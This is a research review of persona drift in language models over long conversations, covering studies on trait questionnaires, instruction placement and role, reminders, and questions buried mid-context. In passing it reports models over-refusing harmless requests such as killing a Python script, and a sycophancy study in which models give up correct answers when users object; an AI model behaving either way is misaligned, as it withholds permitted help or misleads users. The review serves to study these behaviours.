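Li and colleagues suspected that the model was attending less to the system prompt. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, they added up the attention weight on the prompt's tokens while the model wrote its replies in 12 conversations. The prompt's share stayed almost flat within each reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Spreading attention over more tokens would not alone produce these drops, because the model's replies add tokens just as the user's messages do. They propose a geometric explanation,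 based on a simplified transformer, in which the model's own tokens stay in the narrow region of representation space that the prompt occupies, while the user's tokens widen that region. The proof that the region widens treats the user's tokens as random, which they are not in real messages.

They say this shows only that the two declines occur together, and they measured the declines in different models. Their intervention, split-softmax, gives somewhat better evidence. It increases the prompt's share of a head's attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. When $k$ is 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. The personas then held up better, though the model lost some accuracy on a general knowledge test. The result fits the attention explanation, but extra attention to the prompt might also make up for a loss with a different cause.

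### A hundred rounds and ten cuts

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) lengthened the dialogue to 102 rounds and asked about personality. The study was published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, which had 4 to 49 billion parameters. The eight personas were fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. A ninth condition had no persona, and its answers serve as each model's default.

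The user's messages came from two fixed lists. The persona-directed dialogues were interviews about childhood, favourite books and hopes for the future. The goal-oriented dialogues used messages that real people had sent to chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

Running a new dialogue of 102 rounds for every test question would have cost far too much, so the researchers used a method that they call dialogue conditioning:

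1. The model replies to all 102 messages once, and the researchers store the dialogue.
2. They cut it at ten evenly spaced points, $k_i = \lfloor 102\,i/9 \rfloor$ for $i = 0, \dots, 9$, which gives prefixes of 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds.
3. They put each test question after each prefix, with the persona instruction still at the start, and record the answer.

Each answer is therefore an in-place answer at one of ten distances, and no test question follows another. With nine conditions, two kinds of dialogue and two shuffled orders of the messages, each model needed only 36 dialogues. However, each of a dialogue's ten prefixes contains all the shorter ones, so one odd reply at round five is present in nine of the ten measurements.

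For the personality test, the model answered 44 open questions about the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A second model scored each answer from 1 to 5. One of the researchers also scored 50 of the answers, and the two scores agreed exactly in 62% of cases and were within one point in 88%. The researchers then calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the traits were from the character's reference profile and how far they were from the profile of the same model without a persona.

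The first distance grew over the dialogue and the second shrank. Both changes from round 0 were significant, judged by bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals. The researchers plotted these changes but gave exact figures only for related measures. One of these measures counts word patterns that distinguish a persona's answers from the default, such as "Gaston" together with "fights". After the full dialogue, a pattern-mining program found 41.27% fewer such patterns than at the start (95% interval 36.50% to 45.73%). The patterns typical of the default, including "As an AI", became more common in the personas' answers. This increase is the main reason to describe the change as a return to the default, because it shows that the answers came to resemble what the model writes with no persona, rather than becoming erratic.

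Performance declined less in larger models. Across three size classes, each step up reduced the growth in trait error by 4.61 points (0.65 to 8.56), apparently on a 100-point version of the scale. On questions about the character's own life and expertise, each step reduced the loss by 17.90 points (12.86 to 22.95). Even the largest models still showed significant losses.

Giving the model a task made its persona fade sooner, by some measures. In goal-oriented dialogues, replies were significantly less in character from about round 7 to the end, while in interviews this happened only in the last rounds. The traits also came closer to the model's default in goal-oriented dialogues. However, the two kinds of dialogue mostly did not differ in the quality of answers about the character or in the traits' distance from the character's reference profile. The distances may be similar partly because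 a model that starts by exaggerating Gaston's character can move towards its default without getting further from the reference profile.

### Why drift can raise one score and lower another

A simple model of fading treats the answer after $k$ rounds as a mixture:

$$s_k = w_k\, s_{\text{persona}} + (1 - w_k)\, s_{\text{default}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of the persona, which falls from 1 towards 0. Whether a score rises or falls depends only on whether the persona started below or above the default. In an invented example, a model without a persona chooses honesty over kindness in 60% of runs, the records clerk does so in 95%, and a second clerk told to put kindness first does so in 20%. When $w_k$ has fallen to one half, the first clerk chooses honesty in about 78% of runs and the second in 40%. The scores have moved 17 and 20 points in opposite directions, so their average has barely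 changed. A researcher who pools signed changes over many personas can therefore miss the effect.

Refusals are a real example. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar, such as how to kill a Python script. At round 0, the personas refused fewer harmful requests than the default did. Their refusals then rose at every later cut until they matched or passed the default. This rise could be described as decay of the persona or as an improvement in safety. Each step up in model size also reduced the rise in refusals, by 8.75 points (3.93 to 13.57), which is consistent with a single cause.

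The personas began by refusing more harmless requests than the default. These refusals fell in goal-oriented dialogues, as a return to the default would predict, but rose further in interviews. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first explained in character how to stage a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. The measurement is probably sound, since the judge model and the human rater agreed on 98% of refusals. "Reversion to the default" therefore describes every combination of request and dialogue except harmless requests in interviews.

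### Self-reports that stay where they are

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had a similar aim and found almost no change. The study gave seven models personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or no persona. Each model then talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple follow-up questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three of the seven models also acted as observers, rating the conversation so far on the observer's version of the questionnaire without seeing the persona instruction.

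| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Self-reports did not return towards the default of 15: the high persona's score of 28 and the low persona's score of 1 each changed by no more than 0.2 points. The observers' ratings of the high and moderate personas fell, by amounts that depended on the model. For the high persona, they fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues list possible reasons for this decline other than a return to the default: the conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms don't show, the neutral partner gave the model little to react to, and the raters may judge a long transcript differently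 from a short one.

The form of the question may explain the disagreement with Luz de Araujo and colleagues better than the shorter dialogue does. Dialogue length can't fully explain it, because they found a shift at their first cut, after 11 rounds. In the ADHD study, the model rated itself with a number. In the Big Five interviews, the model answered in prose and a judge scored the answer, so the result depends on how strongly the answer expresses the character, as an observer's rating does. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which also uses ADHD profiles, makes the same distinction between elicited self-characterisation and observable expression.

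Answers may also stay steadier when the wording of the persona instruction matches the questions. The ADHD persona instruction describes the symptoms that the questionnaire covers, much as the clerk's instruction names honesty and kindness. Gaston's instruction describes him as charming and conceited but gives no rating for openness or conscientiousness, so the model has to infer those from the character. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of matched wording directly.

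Self-reports can also become more extreme. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) based five personas on published case histories of patients with known scores on a clinical questionnaire. The models discussed eating-related situations for nine exchanges and filled in the questionnaire after the third, sixth and ninth. Average severity rose slightly in four of the five models, by 0.08 to 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6. In the fifth, it fell by a small amount that was not significant.

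Most of these personas had started out more severe than the real patients, so the rise took them further from the reference scores. If error were measured only against a reference profile, this would look like loss of the persona, although the models were exaggerating it. The second distance used by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, from the default, distinguishes exaggeration from loss. The topic of the conversation probably contributed to the rise as well, since Haase and colleagues had the models talk about eating throughout, and every reply added more of the persona to the context.

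### Distance and its rivals

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the fading occurs because the growing dialogue dilutes the persona description. Their design rules out some other explanations but leaves several open.

The persona instruction was always in the context, so truncation cannot explain any change in the models' stated traits. The longest dialogues ranged from 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and the smallest context window held 131,000.

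Total length remains a possible explanation, because it grew together with the distance from the persona instruction. The researchers replotted their results against tokens instead of rounds, and the two kinds of dialogue still differed, so goal-oriented dialogues are not worse merely because they contain more text. But the replotting cannot separate length from distance. Long contexts may also do harm of their own, since the quality of general answers declined late in the goal-oriented dialogues even in the model without a persona. Separating length from distance would require moving the persona instruction while keeping the total length fixed.

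The design only partly addresses topic shifts. Using two shuffled orders makes it less likely that the results depend on which message came last, but the goal-oriented dialogue jumps between unrelated subjects in both orders. Unlike the interview, it also asks the model to do tasks and seldom mentions the character. Any of these differences could speed up the fading. Traits can fade without topic jumps, though, because they also moved in the interviews, which kept returning to the persona. A long dialogue about a single task, such as the clerk's planning inquiry, would help separate the effect of doing tasks from the effect of changing topics, and coding sessions come close to that.

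The model may also imitate its own earlier replies, so that a bland answer at round 30 becomes an example for round 31. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not rule this out, because every prefix contained the model's own replies. In the interviews, the replies were significantly out of character only in the last rounds, but the traits had apparently shifted much earlier, so that early shift can't have come from copying generic replies the model had not yet written. In the goal-oriented dialogues, the replies had already deteriorated by round 7, before the first cut at round 11, so imitation may explain much of the shift there. Xiang's method of swapping the instruction while keeping the later text fixed would test for imitation, as would replacing the bland replies with ones in character.

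The contexts themselves may also become more alike. At round 0, the persona instruction is the only difference between Gaston's context and the default's, and it makes up nearly all the text before the question. After 102 rounds, both contexts contain the same 102 messages from the user. This shared text could cause some of the convergence in word patterns, but it would not by itself explain why Gaston starts to write "As an AI".

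*Model vs. User* (2026) suggests that a prompt's influence weakens with distance, or at least for some reason specific to prompts. It tracks how strongly a model expresses one value over a competing one, such as universalism over power, from the first turn to the last. In some conditions, the assistant was steered towards the value it was less inclined to express, and the simulated user favoured that value too. Steering by prompt led to the most reversion towards the model's usual preference, and the net change was often the opposite of the intended one. Activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations, led to the least reversion, and in several cases the model came to express the value more strongly. This fits an effect of distance, because activation steering normally acts on each new token, whereas a prompt gets further away as the conversation grows. However,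 the two methods may also differ in initial strength, so the comparison is only suggestive. The paper also measures the values expressed in ordinary replies rather than answers to value probes.

### Value questionnaires at several depths

Few studies give a model a value questionnaire at several points in a dialogue. The most careful is still *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a 40-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, power, tradition and security. A model played each of 60 characters from Tolkien's books and talked to a copy of itself about a joke, a poem, chess, grammar or history. The researchers then asked each item separately after the same conversation, so the answers could not affect one another.

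They measured two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability measures whether characters keep their order relative to each other, for example whether Gandalf scores higher on benevolence than Sauron both after a chat about chess and after a joke. Ipsative stability measures whether the ten values keep their order within one character. Both are correlations between conversations of equal length on different topics, so neither directly compares early answers with late ones.

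For Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the steadiest model in the study, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43, and most of the loss came by message 35. In a study of people tested at ages 10 and 12, rank-order stability was 0.57. Ipsative stability did not fall as conversations grew longer, with or without a persona. Each character therefore kept a steady order of values while the differences between characters became less reliable. Kovač and colleagues conclude that the characters drift towards a similar profile, and they suspect that training models to be assistants is the cause.

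A rough calculation shows how large this convergence might be. If real differences between characters have variance $\sigma_p^2$ and the topic and chance add variance $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between two topics is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If $\sigma_e^2$ is constant, a drop from 0.42 to 0.16 means that $\sigma_p^2$ has fallen by about 74% and the typical difference between two characters has shrunk by roughly half. If longer conversations also add noise, the characters have converged less than this.

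Among the 2026 studies, *VALUEFLOW* comes closest to a repeated value questionnaire. It prompts the model for strongly positive or strongly negative benevolence at the first turn only, then asks 100 questions about values in random order in the same conversation, with 50 runs per condition. Both settings drifted towards neutral over the 100 turns, the negative one slightly faster. A default somewhat above neutral could explain that difference. By turn 80, the model can also draw on its 79 earlier answers, so the study can't separate their influence from the effect of distance from the prompt. No study seems to have given a moral foundations questionnaire at several context depths.

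A persona can also appear stable because the model never adopted it. If the persona takes on the model's default values in its first reply and keeps them, its measured drift is zero. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulates societies of personas whose values come from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. By the stricter of its two criteria, 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4% with the small model Gemma-4-E4B. These low rates come from comparing a persona's values in its first two conversations with its values over the whole history, which includes those two. Yet across the population, the simulated values were distorted relative to the survey profiles.

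## Moving or repeating the persona instruction

A researcher can separate the effect of distance from that of context length by moving the persona instruction while keeping the context length fixed and the value question at the end.

In a context of 32,000 tokens, arrangement C puts the records clerk's persona instruction near the start, and arrangement E puts it halfway through. A third arrangement would put it directly before the probe. Primacy predicts that the clerk's preference for honesty will show most strongly when the instruction is near the start, and recency predicts that it will show most strongly when the instruction is next to the probe. If both operate, the instruction should have the least effect halfway through. Simple dilution predicts that its position will make no difference.

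The planning minutes have to be the same each time, with no replies from the model among them that an early instruction could shape.

### Role changes along with position

A chat model receives its context as a series of messages, each labelled with a role (system, user, assistant or tool). Developers train many models to give the system prompt priority over user messages. A persona instruction that appears 30,000 tokens into a session is usually in a user message, so moving the instruction there from the system prompt usually changes its role as well as its position.

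An extra condition, with the instruction in the first user message, separates the two effects. If $S$ is the share of runs in which the model chooses honesty, then

$$S_{\text{late, user}} - S_{\text{early, system}} = (S_{\text{late, user}} - S_{\text{early, user}}) + (S_{\text{early, user}} - S_{\text{early, system}})$$

Moving the persona instruction from the system prompt to the last user message changes both its role and its position. In an invented example, the model chooses honesty in 90% of runs with the instruction in the system prompt, 80% with it in the first user message and 90% with it in the last one. The 10-point drop between the system prompt and the first user message is the effect of role, and the 10-point rise between the first and last user messages is the effect of position. A study that didn't test the first user message would find no effect, because the two cancel out.

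Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, nearly isolates the role effect. Five models had to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word limit, an exact closing sentence and lists of required and forbidden words. A program checked whether each essay followed each rule. Eliav put the rules either in the system prompt or, with the system prompt empty, at the start of the user's message. The rules came before the essay task in both cases, so their position hardly changed.

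With 160 rules, moving the block from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 1.8 points for Qwen 27B and 8.7 for Gemini Flash, and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Eliav also estimated the number of rules at which compliance dropped off. Moving the block lowered this number from about 82 to 46 for Gemini Flash and raised it slightly, from 98 to 104, for Claude Haiku.

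These prompts contained many more rules than persona instructions usually do, and when there were 80 or more, almost no essay followed them all. The study is also a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. Still, a researcher can't assume that an instruction has a stronger effect in the system prompt, or use a figure from one model to correct for the effect of message role in another.

Models that converse in speech show the same problem more strongly. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) told such models to keep a certain emotion, accent, volume or speed throughout a conversation. Most followed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's first message. For a sad voice, the drop was about 30% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4o mini. The drop appeared in the first reply, before a long conversation could have weakened the instruction.

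*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared putting instructions in the system prompt, the user's message or the tool layer, and repeating them, across 192 sessions with AI agents. The instructions concerned how to do a task, such as opening files one at a time instead of in a batch. Agents complied in 26% of cases when the instruction was in the tool layer, against a comparison figure of 55%. Software usually lists an agent's tools near the start of the context, so role probably explains more of this gap than distance does.

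Shin concludes that the content of an instruction matters four times as much as its position, based on an $\eta^2$ of 0.358 for content and 0.089 for position. This measure is the share of the variation in compliance that differences between conditions account for. Shin reports the content figure under a separate experiment, which compared a plain request with versions that forbade batch reading, invoked a senior auditor or mentioned a deadline. Models complied with the plain request in none of 60 sessions, while compliance with the deadline version ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the model. Because $\eta^2$ depends on how much the chosen conditions differ, this extreme range inflates the figure for content. Other phrasings or placements could give a different ratio.

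### Moving an instruction without changing its role

The cleanest test of placement comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user disagrees. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which a user asks a question, the model answers, and the user objects. The objection ends with an instruction to give only the correct answer, concisely. They moved that instruction, unchanged, from the objection to the original question, which is also a user message.

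When the instruction was in the earlier message, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in was 5.1 percentage points lower, and Qwen3-4B's was 0.7 points higher. An equivalence test indicated that any true effect on Qwen3-4B was smaller than 4.5 points in either direction. Without that test, the Qwen3-4B result might only have meant that the sample was too small to detect an effect.

A multiple-choice version, in which the instruction was to answer with a single letter, produced larger but less reliable effects. On the same 36 questions, moving that instruction to the earlier message raised the rate of giving in by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. The difference between the two models had a p-value of 0.0059, but it was not significant after correcting for all 41 comparisons in the main analysis. The wording also differed slightly between the two placements.

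The lengths of the replies suggest that position mattered because Llama-3.1-8B mostly stopped following the letter-only instruction after one exchange. When the instruction was in the objection, the model's median reply to the objection was one character long. When the instruction was in the question, one exchange earlier, the median was 284 characters. Qwen3-4B replied with one character in both cases, so this recency effect also depends on the model.

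An instruction makes a message longer, and the extra words alone might change the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the objection ended with a sentence that contained no instruction: "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." Its length was within one token of their milder instruction, which was to answer concisely. The sentence changed the rate of giving in by about one percentage point or less in the two Qwen models, but raised it from 59.5% to 70.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. So a length-matched sentence is a useful control, but it may itself affect the answer. In Llama's case, perhaps the rate rose because the sentence implied that the user was serious.

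The same design would work for the records clerk. An identically worded persona instruction would appear in the first user message in one condition and in the last in the other. In each condition, a neutral passage of equal length would fill the other position. The two contexts would then have the same length, number of messages and roles.

### When a model infers role from position

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) complicate this division in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to carry out the task in the system prompt and to treat the user's text only as material for that task. In the roughly 2,300 training examples, the task instruction came at the very beginning.

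The fine-tuned model became unreliable when general sentences, such as a statement that it was an AI assistant, came before the task instruction. In one test, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm after the instruction. Because these sentences carry meaning, the researchers also inserted tokens without content. In another test, they added no text and changed only the position numbers, so that the model processed the task instruction as if it were further from the start. In both tests, the model followed the instruction less the further it was from the start.

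So the model had learned to prioritize the tokens nearest the start, whatever their role label. This habit of following early text is different from an attention sink. It weakened when Wang and colleagues added training examples with other text ahead of the task instruction.

This is the most direct evidence for primacy in how models treat instructions. It implies that even the operator's 200 tokens of general rules, which come before the records clerk's persona instruction, could weaken the persona. However, the researchers created the effect by fine-tuning small models on examples that all had the same layout. A commercial model has presumably seen many system prompt layouts in training, so its preference for early text may be much weaker.

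### Adding a second copy

Developers who worry that instructions will lose their effect more often repeat them than move them. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, tested repetition with 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions. They placed up to 64,000 tokens of earlier questions and answers before each one. The task description, including the required answer format, appeared either only at the top or again directly before the science question.

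The table gives accuracy after 64,000 tokens of questions about subjects such as history and law. The last column comes from another part of the study, in which ordinary chat filled the context and the description appeared only before the question.

| Model | No earlier text | Description at top | At top and before question | Before question only, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 31.5% | 34.5% | 35.2% |
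| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 19.0% | 36.2% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 12.8% | 43.8% | 42.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 46.0% | 53.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 35.5% | 51.0% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 20.5% | 41.6% | 39.2% |

Gemini Flash scored 12.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It had probably stopped answering in the required form, since losing scientific knowledge would be unlikely to push its score below chance. Adding a second copy of the description restored most of the loss. Claude Haiku's score had dropped little, and its three-point gain is within the variation between runs.

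The gain is consistent with recency, but it could also come from having two copies of the instruction instead of one. A condition with only the late copy would separate these explanations. The last column is the closest to that condition, and its scores are mostly close to the repeated ones. This suggests that the late copy produced most of the gain, but the filler was different, so the comparison can't confirm it. These are also older models, and newer ones may lose less in the first place.

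The number of tokens is an unlikely explanation. A second copy of the clerk's persona instruction would raise its share of a 32,000-token context from 0.9% to 1.9%, which would make little difference if the instruction's influence depended only on that share.

### What a reminder contains and when it comes

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested repeating the persona instruction. In 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models that had not seen the persona instruction rated the symptoms visible in them from 0 to 54.

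The researchers tested three kinds of reminder. The first repeated the whole persona instruction, and the second was only a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt and reflect it naturally. The researchers gave these two either at three fixed points or whenever the rating had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. They gave the third kind only after such a change, and a monitoring model wrote it as new instructions about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong.

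Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The table shows how fast ratings fell from the second rating on, the first that reminders could affect.

| Reminder | Timing | Points lost per rating | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.39 | none |
| Two sentences | fixed | 1.86 | 22% |
| Two sentences | after a change | 1.74 | 27% |
| Whole persona | fixed | 1.56 | 35% |
| Whole persona | after a change | 1.47 | 38% |
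| Specific behaviour | after a change | 0.32 | 87% |

Waiting for a change before giving a reminder had no clear advantage over giving reminders at fixed points, even though it usually led to more reminders (a median of four or five, compared with three). Repeating the whole persona slowed the decline more than the two sentences did, by 0.28 points per rating (95% interval 0.10 to 0.46). This advantage was not statistically significant for either the strong or the moderate persona alone.

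The 87% figure calls for more caution because the same 18 symptoms were used to guide the student and to determine the result. The monitoring model received the rating for each symptom on the judges' scale and generated instructions on which ones the student should adjust. Leins and colleagues acknowledge that this may have fitted the conversation to the questionnaire without making the persona more faithful. The target was also the student's own first rating, so a persona that was poor at the start would not have improved.

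Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, which makes it possible to see how long its effect lasted. Ratings rose by an average of 0.82 points across intervals with a reminder of the whole persona and fell by an average of 5.19 across intervals without one in the same conversations. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the intervals without a reminder include the steep decline at the start. Even so, the reminders worked mostly while they were in the context. The replies written under their influence stayed in the conversation but were evidently not enough by themselves to sustain the persona.

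The reminders came in the user role but began with "System:", so this study also can't separate the effect of role from the effect of position. It doesn't show whether the same text would work as well in an ordinary user message.

### From rules and behaviour to stated values

Together, the experiments are fairly convincing evidence of a recency effect in instruction following. A late copy of the instruction restored the answer format in most of the models that Hankache and colleagues tested, and the ADHD persona stayed visible for about as long as the reminders were present. The evidence for primacy is narrower because it comes from models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned. None of these studies moved a persona instruction while keeping the value probe, total length and role fixed, so they don't show whether the instruction works better at the start or the end of the context.

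Most of these studies measured whether a model followed a rule. A rule about format applies to every reply, and a program can detect violations. The clerk's ranking of honesty over kindness rarely affects a reply, although a value probe tests it directly. The recency effect probably runs in the same direction for stated values, but there is no good reason to expect it to be the same size.

The form of the question should matter too, because a late persona instruction will probably change open answers about values more than ratings on a scale. Leins and colleagues measured symptoms visible in conversation, which faded quickly. In the earlier ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the models' numerical ratings of themselves barely changed over 18 turns, so a reminder would have had almost nothing to correct.

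### A reminder beside a value probe

Suppose the researcher repeats the clerk's persona instruction after 31,000 tokens of minutes, immediately asks whether honesty or kindness matters more, and gets "honesty" in 95 of 100 runs. This result doesn't show whether the persona lasted through the minutes, because the model has just read an instruction that contains the answer. A model that saw the instruction only after the minutes might answer the same way.

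Two comparisons can tell these apart. The first removes the original persona instruction and keeps only the reminder. In an invented example, the model chooses honesty in 95% of runs with both instructions and 94% with the reminder alone, so the original instruction adds one point. Without any reminder, the model chooses honesty in 75% of runs with the original instruction and 60% without it, a 15-point difference. The reminder hides this effect by pushing both scores near the maximum. The second comparison uses a reminder that puts kindness first. If the model's choice changes with it, the probe mainly measures obedience to the latest instruction.

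A reminder that names no value, such as the two-sentence one Leins and colleagues used, does not reveal the answer, because the model still has to find the value in the original instruction. But with the reminder, the probe measures what the model can retrieve when told to look rather than what it expresses unprompted.

In their speech experiments, Lin and colleagues asked models to state their style instruction before each later reply. GPT-4o mini named the sad voice correctly every time, but it still used that voice less often in later turns than in the first. The share of its replies in a sad voice fell by an average of 65.3 points without the question and 30.3 points with it. Step-Audio 2 mini, which often recalled the instruction wrongly, barely improved. Asking the clerk what its instructions say about honesty could likewise change its next answer about what matters to it. A short anchor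 exchange, like those researchers have tried in coding sessions, could do the same.

Whether to include the reminder in the test depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the town council's assistant will receive its persona again before every reply, testing it with the reminder next to the question matches how people will use it. To find out whether the value stays restored without the reminder, the researcher should remove it, let the model write several more replies, and then ask the question.

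## Questions placed in the middle and answered at the end

A model is unlikely to overlook a question that comes last, right after a reminder of its persona. When the answer is deferred, as in arrangement D, the question is in the middle of the context, and the model may overlook it. Users create the same arrangement when they type a question and paste a long document after it.

### Moving the question itself

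Liu and colleagues always kept a copy of the question at the end. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the question's position in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. Their test, the Context Rot Evaluation, puts one problem either at the end of a context or in the middle, with filler on both sides. The total length stays the same, so the comparison corresponds to arrangements C and D.

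Each condition used 50 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a standard mathematics dataset. The test covered nine models at context lengths of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens (8K, 32K and 64K). The filler was other word problems with worked solutions, word problems without solutions, or prose from Wikipedia and the news.

The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end of a 64K context to the middle. The last four models are newer releases from the same developers.

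| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered questions | Neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | not reported |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | not reported |

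When the problem was at the end, accuracy was between 82% and 100% in every cell of this table, so the models could solve such problems in a long context. With worked solutions as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 8% when the problem moved to the middle, while GLM-5.1's did not fall. The largest drop, 94 percentage points, occurred in two of the older models.

With worked solutions, three of the four newer models stayed within 4 points of their accuracy when the question was at the end. All four lost accuracy at every length with unanswered questions, by 16 to 56 points. Writing out a chain of reasoning first did not clearly help, since accuracy fell both for GLM-5.1, which ran without it, and for the other three, which ran with it.

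The drop was often larger in longer contexts, but not always. For MiMo-v2-Flash with worked solutions, it grew from 12 points at 8K to 24 at 32K and 88 at 64K. With unanswered questions, the same model's drop was 76 points at 8K, 20 at 32K and 94 at 64K.

With only fifty problems per cell, the margin of error is about 14 points either way when accuracy is near 50%, and most of the 64K cells come from a single random selection. With a second selection, one of DeepSeek-V3.2's scores rose from 76% to 90%. The drops of 50 points or more are too large to attribute to sampling error, but a 10-point difference between two models could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test at 8K with multiple-choice science questions and worked solutions, all nine models did worse in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen's drop was statistically significant.

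### Answers to the wrong question

In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the context matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems. For problems at the end, 22% did, mostly by coincidence, because the answers to school problems tend to be small whole numbers.

A breakdown of Qwen's wrong answers suggests two kinds of error. With worked solutions at 8K, every wrong answer to a problem in the middle was the answer to the last filler problem, which came just before the model's reply. With unanswered questions at 32K, 89% of the wrong answers matched the answer to some filler problem, but only 3% matched the answer to the last one. Those answers did not appear in the context, so apart from coincidences, the model must have picked another problem and solved it.

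This raises a doubt about calling the result mid-context neglect. A model that answers the wrong problem in a context full of unanswered ones may still have processed the right one. Zhang and colleagues concede that interference from similar questions might be a narrower description of their result than sensitivity to position. The results with neutral prose support that reading. Without other questions in the context, three of the five older models stayed within 2 points at 64K, and GLM-4.7-FlashX's drop was not statistically significant. Only Qwen clearly lost accuracy from position alone, by about 30 points when Zhang and colleagues combined two random selections.

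*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that filler mattered in a similar way in small Pythia models. A statement that contradicted what a model had learned in training usually had the least influence when it was placed between other statements about capital cities. This pattern did not appear when the filler was ordinary prose.

Neighbouring questions can also interfere with a question at the very end. In three models, accuracy on the multiple-choice science questions fell by 28 to 46 points when the target question came last, after other unanswered science questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to confusion between questions with the same A-to-D format. A values questionnaire whose items all use the same five-point scale has the same weakness, and an in-place answer doesn't remove it.

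### Repeating the task and copying it to the end

Zhang and colleagues added two diagnostics. In one, the problem appears twice, both times in the middle, and in the other it appears once in the middle and once at the end. The table shows accuracy at 8K for six of the nine models. The filler text was worked solutions for Qwen and unanswered questions for the others.

| Model | End only | Middle only | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
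|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98% | 22% | 70% | 98% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94% | 40% | 92% | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |

Repeating the problem in the middle makes it more prominent while keeping it away from the end. With the repetition, Kimi k2.5 recovered almost completely, but Qwen did not improve. Kimi's difficulty was therefore probably not due to the position itself. The repetition may have marked which of the many questions needed an answer.

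Adding a copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end, so the filler had not made the problem too hard for them. The cause is less clear, because the extra copy changes recency, repetition and prominence together. Repetition can help by itself. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), giving the whole prompt twice improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and worsened none, while padding of the same length did not help. Recency is the better explanation for Qwen, since repeating the problem in the middle left its accuracy at 4%.

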